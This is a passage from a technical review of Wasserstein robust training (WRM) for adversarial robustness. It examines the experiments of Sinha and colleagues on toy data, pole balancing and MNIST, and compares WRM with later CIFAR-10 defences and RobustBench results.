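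The main weaknesses of Theorem 3 remain. $D_n$ uses covering numbers that require closeness at every input, so it is far too large for deep networks trained on realistic amounts of data. The guarantee still concerns the average of a bounded loss, which does not match classification error. It also assumes that the adversary's maximization is solved exactly and that training gets within a known distance of the best parameters. Nobody can currently check the second assumption for a deep network, even when $\gamma$ is large, because the convergence theorem for WRM guarantees only a nearly stationary point.

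## Experiments with small and large perturbations

The statistical bounds are too loose to predict how well WRM protects a real network, so the evidence that it works in practice comes from experiments. Sinha and colleagues tested it on artificial points in a plane, a simulated control task and MNIST. WRM's advantage over other methods was largest when the perturbations were small. It shrank as they grew, and in some comparisons WRM did worse.

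### A disc inside a ring

Sinha and colleagues made the artificial data by drawing points from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution and labelling them by whether they lay within $\sqrt2$ of the origin. They then deleted every point between 1.09 and 1.84 from the origin, which left a wide gap between a disc and the ring around it. They trained small networks, with hidden layers of four and two units, on these data by ordinary training, by the fast gradient method (a single step of fixed Euclidean length) and by WRM with $\gamma=2$. The length of the single step was the square root of the radius WRM achieved.

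With ELUs, this penalty made the objective strongly concave over the training data, and WRM's decision boundary was symmetric around the disc. WRM's boundary was uneven with ReLUs, and the other two methods produced uneven boundaries with either activation. This fits the theory, since gradient ascent can miss the worst perturbation in a ReLU network. Smooth activations can't be the whole explanation, because the ELU networks trained without WRM also had uneven boundaries. But the evidence is a few pictures of tiny networks, whose boundaries probably depend a good deal on their initial weights.

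WRM also placed the boundary farther out than the other methods. Any circle inside the gap classifies every point correctly, so ordinary training does little to favour one over another. About 70% of the points belong to the disc, and there are about 1.8 times as many points per unit of radius at the disc's edge as at the ring's inner edge. An adversary can therefore push more points across the boundary from the inside than from the outside, so moving the boundary outwards lowers the average loss. Because WRM minimises this average, it leaves the innermost points of the ring with less protection.

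Sinha and colleagues also used these data to check the certificate. They ran the penalised adversary on test points at many penalties and recorded how far it moved the points and how high the loss rose. The certificate, without its statistical term, was just above these losses near the achieved radius and stayed above them elsewhere. The result was the same on MNIST. The check is weaker at large radii, where the penalties are low and gradient ascent may miss the true maximum, so the recorded losses may be too small.

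### Balancing a pole

In the control task, an agent had to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. It used reinforcement learning, finding by trial and error which actions brought the most reward. An episode lasted at most 400 steps and ended early if the pole tipped too far or the cart strayed too far. The agent's algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a table of the expected future reward for each action in each state. Sinha and colleagues divided the pole's angle into 30 intervals and its rate of change into 15, so with two actions the table had 900 entries.

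In the robust version, an adversary replaces each state that the simulator produces with a nearby one that has a lower reward, and $\gamma$ is again the price of moving. The reward is $e^{-|\psi|}$, where $\psi$ is the pole's angle from the vertical, so the adversary tips the pole a little further at every step. With squared distance as the cost, the extra tilt is $e^{-|\psi|}/(2\gamma)$, where $\psi$ is the angle after the push. (In general the adversary also considers future rewards, but Sinha and colleagues left these out here.)

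They then changed the physics and tested both agents without further training. They doubled or halved the pole's mass and length, and made gravity five times stronger or weaker. The table gives the average episode length over 1,000 trials.

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavy pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Short pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |
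| Light pole, long pole or weak gravity | 400.0 | 400.0 |

The standard errors are below 5 steps, so chance variation between trials doesn't explain the differences. The robust agent also learned faster in the original environment, and Sinha and colleagues suspect that the perturbations made it explore more.

They compared the robust agent only with the ordinary agent, because the radius of the Wasserstein ball changes with the agent's behaviour, so there is no obvious perturbation size to use for the fast gradient method. Without a comparison to random tilts of a similar size, we can't tell whether the agent benefited from facing the worst nearby state or simply from practising with a less stable pole. Goodfellow and colleagues had included such a control for images and found that random noise helped very little.

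### MNIST with small perturbations

For MNIST, Sinha and colleagues used a network with three convolutional layers, ELUs and a fully connected output layer. The average training image has a Euclidean length of 9.21, and they set the penalty $\gamma$ to 0.04 times that length, or about 0.37. With this penalty, the adversary gains from moving an image by a tenth of the average length only if the move raises the loss by more than 0.31. The inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images.

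The experiments compared WRM with ordinary training, the fast gradient method, its iterated version and PGD adversarial training. The last three used Euclidean perturbations with the same root-mean-square size as WRM's. All five networks classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly, so robust training barely reduced accuracy at this perturbation size.

Sinha and colleagues then attacked the networks with 15 steps of PGD, limiting either the Euclidean length of the perturbation or the largest change to any pixel. All the adversarially trained networks made fewer errors than the ordinary one. The WRM network made the fewest under both limits, although it was trained only against Euclidean perturbations. Fast gradient attacks, with one step or several, gave similar results.

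To find out why, Sinha and colleagues ran the penalised adversary against all five networks and measured the average squared distance it moved the test images. This distance differed between networks by orders of magnitude, and it was smallest for WRM at almost every penalty. A short distance indicates small gradients around the images. They also took an image of an 8 and lowered the penalty until each network misclassified it. The PGD-trained network then predicted a 0, and the WRM network predicted a 3. WRM's errors usually looked reasonable to a human because the perturbation had made one digit resemble another.

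The short moves are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because WRM trains against this same adversary and would be expected to do best against it. Small gradients can also be a symptom of gradient masking. The changed digits are more convincing, since an attack that follows useless gradients would be unlikely to produce a recognisable 3. An attack that doesn't use gradients would have been a more direct test for masking.

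### Lower penalties and larger attacks

Sinha and colleagues next trained WRM networks at a range of penalties and attacked all of them with one fixed penalised adversary. Networks trained against a weaker adversary than this one got worse gradually. Training with a lower $\gamma$ made the networks more robust, but each further reduction helped less. They suggest this is because the inner search becomes unreliable at small $\gamma$. That may be right, but gains against a fixed attack also have to level off once few errors remain, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

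They repeated the main comparison with $\gamma$ halved to 0.02 times the average image length, or about 0.18, and with larger attacks. The objective was not strongly concave for over 10% of the data, up from 2%. If they checked the curvature only at the images themselves, the true share could be much higher. The differences between the training methods became harder to see.

### Limits on the largest pixel change

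To compare WRM with defences that limit the change to each pixel, Sinha and colleagues averaged the largest pixel change in each of WRM's perturbations and used the result as the limit $\epsilon$ for the other methods. WRM performed about as well as these methods when $\epsilon$ was small. When $\epsilon$ was large, it was more accurate on clean images and under imperceptible attacks, with or without a per-pixel limit, but less accurate under large attacks, especially those with a per-pixel limit.

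This way of choosing $\epsilon$ gives the other methods a much stronger training adversary. Suppose WRM moves an image by a Euclidean distance of 1 and changes no pixel by more than 0.2. The competing adversary can then change all 784 pixels by 0.2, which is a distance of 5.6. A network trained on perturbations that large should do better under large attacks and worse on clean images, whichever algorithm produced the perturbations. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether it is better to train with a penalty or a fixed limit.

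One can also train WRM against pixel limits by using the square of the largest pixel change as the transport cost, but then no $\gamma$ guarantees a single maximum. Plain gradient ascent is also slow, because the penalty's gradient reduces the change only in whichever pixels changed most.

Sinha and colleagues' heuristic, a proximal algorithm, pulls back all the large changes together. It first takes a step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of the loss, ignoring the penalty. Let $v_i$ be the absolute change in pixel $i$ after this step. The algorithm then caps every change at the value $b$ that minimises

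$$\gamma\eta\, b^2+\frac12\sum_{i:\,v_i>b}(v_i-b)^2,$$

which balances the penalty against staying close to where the gradient step ended. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_{i:\,v_i>b}(v_i-b)=2\gamma\eta\, b.$$

With three pixels, changes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and $2\gamma\eta=1$, the cap is 0.267. The first two changes shrink to 0.267 and the third stays as it is. If $2\gamma\eta$ is 4, the cap falls to 0.133. Sorting the changes is enough to find the cap exactly. (The closed formula printed in the 2018 proposition generally disagrees with this equation, which comes from its proof and is correct.)

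The capping step is exact, but the loss can have many peaks, so the search may stop at one that isn't the highest. In tests against other networks trained with pixel limits, this version of WRM showed trends similar to the Euclidean version's at both small and large budgets.

### Independent tests on harder images

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, trained networks with WRM on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they set the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ to 0.002 times the average image length, using a multiplier 20 times smaller than for MNIST. Their other figures imply an average length of about 49 for CIFAR-10, so $\lambda$ was about 0.1. Their penalty term is $\frac\lambda2\|\delta\|^2$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation, so the concavity condition is $\lambda>L$, which would require the curvature constant $L$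 to be below about 0.1. Their ReLU networks have no finite $L$, so for them WRM was a heuristic whatever the value of $\lambda$.

They also gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels. AlexNet memorised these, and WRM, fast gradient and PGD training each delayed this only slightly. This shows how weak the 2018 certificate is. If ten labels are equally likely and unrelated to the images, no network can have an expected loss below $\log 10$, or about 2.3, yet the loss on the training images can get close to zero. The statistical term in Theorem 3 doesn't depend on the labels, so for such a network it must be at least about 2.3, which is the loss of a uniform guess.

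Farnia and colleagues reduced overfitting with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can amplify its input. This also lowers the layer-by-layer bound on the curvature, which brings a smooth network closer to meeting WRM's condition. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation raised test accuracy under attack by 4 percentage points with WRM, 9 with the fast gradient method and 11 with PGD training. Each gain is measured against the same method without spectral normalisation, so the gains don't show which method is best.

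These findings and the better results of Yang and colleagues' noise-based training support Sinha and colleagues' statements that their statistical bounds are very loose for deep networks and that WRM is not the strongest choice for larger perturbations. But they don't settle whether WRM beats PGD adversarial training when the changes to a colour photograph are imperceptible, which is the case WRM was designed for.

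Some later work on Wasserstein robustness uses other baselines. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) compares a new method with PGD adversarial training, the approach of Bui and colleagues and one other distributional method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The experiments track accuracy under attack over 200 epochs because it can peak and then decline as the network overfits. This decline also occurs with TRADES, but it is less severe than with PGD training. The main comparison measures robustness with 10 steps of PGD, fewer than Sinha and colleagues used.

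### Why MNIST and 15 attack steps are weak evidence today

MNIST is an unusually easy data set to defend. Most of its pixels are close to black or white, so a network can remove many small perturbations by rounding each pixel to one or the other. This does not work for colour photographs such as those in CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues' networks were about twice as accurate under attack on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, at the perturbation size chosen for each data set.

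An attack with 15 steps can also make a network look more robust than it is, and adding steps doesn't always fix this. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with a variant of the fast gradient sign method kept 51.31% accuracy against 50 steps of PGD, but only 42.43% against AutoAttack. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

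The same experiments show that robustness to small perturbations can be a poor guide to robustness to larger ones. With a limit of 2/255, a network trained with the plain fast gradient sign method had 74.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, only slightly less than the best of the four methods tested. With a limit of 8/255, the network learned to resist the one-step attack it was trained on but not stronger attacks. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%, although it still classified 84.89% of clean images correctly.

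RobustBench, which ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack or a stronger attack where one is known, has similar cases. Its CIFAR-10 ranking for a pixel limit of 8/255 includes several published defences with less than 2% accuracy. One of them, *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2020), trains a network so that its input gradients resemble natural images, but the network's accuracy is only 0.26%. A network can therefore have gradients that make sense to a human without being robust, which weakens the evidence from WRM's changed digits.

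AutoAttack can also be too weak. One network in the ranking kept 71.28% accuracy against it, but only 64.20% when the attackers also used adversarial examples made for another network. By contrast, the measured accuracy of PGD adversarial training has fallen only slightly, from the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 to 44.04%.

### The strongest CIFAR-10 defences

As of April 2026, WRM is not among the 99 entries in RobustBench's ranking for the 8/255 pixel limit. The top entry is a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), with 73.71% accuracy under attack. It was trained on 300 million generated images, or 6,000 for every real image in the CIFAR-10 training set. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which used 50 million, is fifth. For Euclidean perturbations of length 0.5, the 2023 method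 reached about 85% accuracy under attack.

| Training method | Network | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling-law study | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Better diffusion models | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| PGD adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
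| Ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |

The leading methods still train on perturbed images and limit each image's perturbation separately, much as Mądry and colleagues did. Much of the improvement comes from more training data. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) has two entries in the ranking with the same architecture. The one trained with additional images scores 65.87%, and the other scores 57.14%. The best entry that lists neither additional nor generated images scores 58.09%. Three of the five strong networks studied in *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* had also used extra images. Nobody has entered a WRM network of comparable size trained on comparable data, so WRM's absence from the ranking doesn't show that its objective is worse.

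Proving that a network is robust at this perturbation size has been much harder than training one to resist attacks. A small convolutional network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020) has a proven accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under attack, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. But it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, about half as many as the leading networks.

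The ranking also uses a separate limit for each image, which is a weaker threat model than WRM's shared budget. Le and colleagues measured the difference on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the data set, using a network from one of RobustBench's top ten methods. It classified 73.85% of clean images correctly. Attacks with a limit of 8/255 per image reduced this to 39.43%. Accuracy fell to 14.70% or lower when the limit applied to the root mean square of the images' largest pixel changes, and to 1.86% when it applied to their average.
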